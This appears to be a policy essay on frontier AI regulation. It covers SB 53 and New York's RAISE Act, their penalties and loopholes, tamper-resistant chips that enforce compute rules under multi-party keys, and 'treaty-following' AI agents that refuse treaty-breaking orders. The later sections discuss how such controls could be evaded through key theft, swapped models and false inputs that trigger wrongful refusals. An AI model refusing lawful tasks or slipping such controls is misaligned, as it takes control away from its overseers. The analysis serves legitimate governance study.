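SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). These are developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. They must review the framework every year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) says the law does not define that term.

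This stops a developer from ignoring its published framework, but not from weakening it. Anthropic published a long explanation when it dropped its pause commitment in February, and that is roughly all the law requires. Nobody has to find the justification convincing. Since the deadline falls after the change, a developer could also release a model under looser rules and publish those rules almost a month later. A better law would require developers to publish a weaker rule 60 days before it took effect, with an exception for urgent changes that make the rules stricter.

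The justification still gives employees, customers and journalists a statement they can compare with the old text, and it makes it harder for the developer to give a different reason later. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can issue rules under the act, and could use them to define what counts as a proper justification.

SB 53's fines are low, at most $1 million per violation. That is less than a day's sales for the smallest company the law covers, which has revenue of about $500 million a year. If a company has a 50% chance of having to pay, the fine deters only violations worth less than $500,000 to it. A developer that commits several violations might pay several fines, but most of the deterrent probably comes from the publicity of a lawsuit by the state. The bill originally set a maximum of $10 million, which lawmakers cut before passing it, according to an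 analysis by the California Legislature.

New York's law was cut back in a similar way after the legislature passed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She has often used this procedure, called a chapter amendment, instead of a veto (New York Law Journal, 2025). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

| Subject | Bill as passed | Law after the amendments |
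|---|---|---|
| Highest fine for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Highest fine for later violations | $30 million | $3 million |
| Test for a large developer | Based on computation | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Who receives the safety reports | Attorney general | The new office |

The figures on fines and revenue come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and the change of office from MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amendments kept the core duty on large developers to implement, publish and adhere to a framework, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. They also brought the law close to California's, so a developer that changes its framework will face similar rules in both states. However, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier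 AI Models* (2026) notes that other provisions still differ markedly from California's.

Hochul's demand resembled a late condition, but she had never accepted the bill and could have vetoed it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This is a fair reason to rewrite definitions, but it doesn't explain the 90% cut in fines, which resulted more from lobbying by technology companies and the wish to match California.

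The federal government could also override both laws. Days before Hochul signed, Donald Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI, the National Law Review reported. The order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft a federal law that would override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress would have to pass a statute that displaces state rules, which lawyers call preemption, or a court would have to find that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. If Congress preempted the state laws without setting an equivalent duty, the frameworks would become voluntary promises again.

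SB 53's threshold is a less obvious weakness. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 fell below it. As training becomes more efficient, a new developer could build a very capable model without coming under the law.

### Chips that need several keys

Laws and deposits punish a party after it breaks a rule, while a technical lock is meant to make the breach impossible. In 2025, James Petrie and colleagues proposed a lock called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-resistant case with a second processor that monitors its work. This processor could also block a job that broke the agreed rules, whereas on-chip measurement would only record what the chip had run. If someone opened the case, the chip would disable itself.

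The guarantees are flexible because the parties can update the rules. The processor would accept a new rule only if it were digitally signed by enough of the keyholders, such as the American government, the Chinese government and an international agency, so no government could loosen the compute limit on its own chips by reinterpreting the agreement's wording.

Choosing how many signatures to require involves a tradeoff. Suppose each of three keys has a 10% chance of being stolen, each holder has a 10% chance of refusing a change that everyone needs, and these events are independent.

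| Signatures required | Chance that thieves can change the rules | Chance that a needed change fails |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

If only two of the three parties had to agree, one government and the agency could impose rules on the other government's chips. Both governments would therefore probably insist on a veto and accept a high risk of deadlock, even though a two-of-three rule looks like the best compromise.

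If the keyholders can't agree on updates, a mistaken rule could stay in force. A compute limit, for example, has to fall every year to stay equally strict, but the chips would go on enforcing the old one. If the designers instead make permissions expire unless the keyholders renew them, a dispute over tariffs could shut down data centres that run hospitals. A veto over updates also gives its holder a new means of hold-up. A government that urgently needed an exception to defend its networks would have to concede whatever the other keyholder demanded. The parties could reduce this danger by programming a short emergency exception into the chips from the start, with a fixed limit on how often each side may use it.

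Nobody has shown that such a chip would withstand a determined state, which could keep thousands in its own laboratories and spend years trying to open them. Governments also own millions of older chips without the lock, and a country with its own factories could make more. Anyone who stole enough keys could also switch off a rival's AI systems at the start of a war, so military planners may refuse to depend on the chips. The first uses will probably be in civilian data centres, where a failure would do less harm and inspectors could replace a faulty design.

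### AI agents that follow a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests using software to hold governments to a treaty. A government would deploy AI agents that obey its instructions but refuse any that would break a particular treaty. The agents might handle logistics, trade, intelligence or military work. It argues that governments could then promise how their agents will behave, with less intrusive monitoring of every order they give.

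An agent of this kind would be most useful against quiet breaches. A minister who wanted to ignore an export rule could no longer tell the software to do so, and would have to find human staff or another system to do it. The agent would do much less to prevent an open demand for new terms, because officials can still make one themselves.

The agents would have to interpret the treaty, so the old problems of interpretation would return. The article considers having agents apply the general rules of the Vienna Convention, or having the treaty set special rules of interpretation and name a body to settle disputes. The second method is safer. In 1985 an American agent following the ABM Treaty would have had to choose between the narrow and broad readings, and the Vienna rules did not settle that argument among experienced lawyers. If each government trained its own agents, each could train them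 to prefer its own reading. A shared set of test cases, which both sides' agents must answer the same way before deployment, would catch some of these differences.

Whether this is feasible also depends on whether inspectors can tell which agent a government is using. The government could show them a treaty-following model and run another one elsewhere, or retrain the approved model after the inspection. Treaty-following agents therefore reduce the need to watch every instruction, but inspectors would have to check the software itself. That may be less intrusive, since they could test a copy of the model without seeing the government's instructions.

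The security objection resembles the one against locked chips. An enemy could feed an agent false information that made a lawful defence look like a violation, and the agent would refuse to help when it was most needed. Armed forces already dislike refusals they don't control, as the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic showed. They would have more reason to accept such refusals if the rival's agents had the same restriction, but each side would need good evidence that the other's agents did.

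A treaty can also contain a mistake, or a rule that made sense when the parties signed but later became dangerous. Human officials sometimes bend such a rule with everyone's silent approval. An agent that always follows the text would keep applying the rule until the parties formally amended it. The designers could let agents pause and ask a joint panel when a rule produces a plainly absurd result, much as the Vienna Convention lets a reader look beyond a treaty's text in such cases. This would restore some human discretion, and also some room for reopening the agreement. That seems acceptable for now, because nobody has enough experience with such agents to trust them with a rule that people can't quickly correct.
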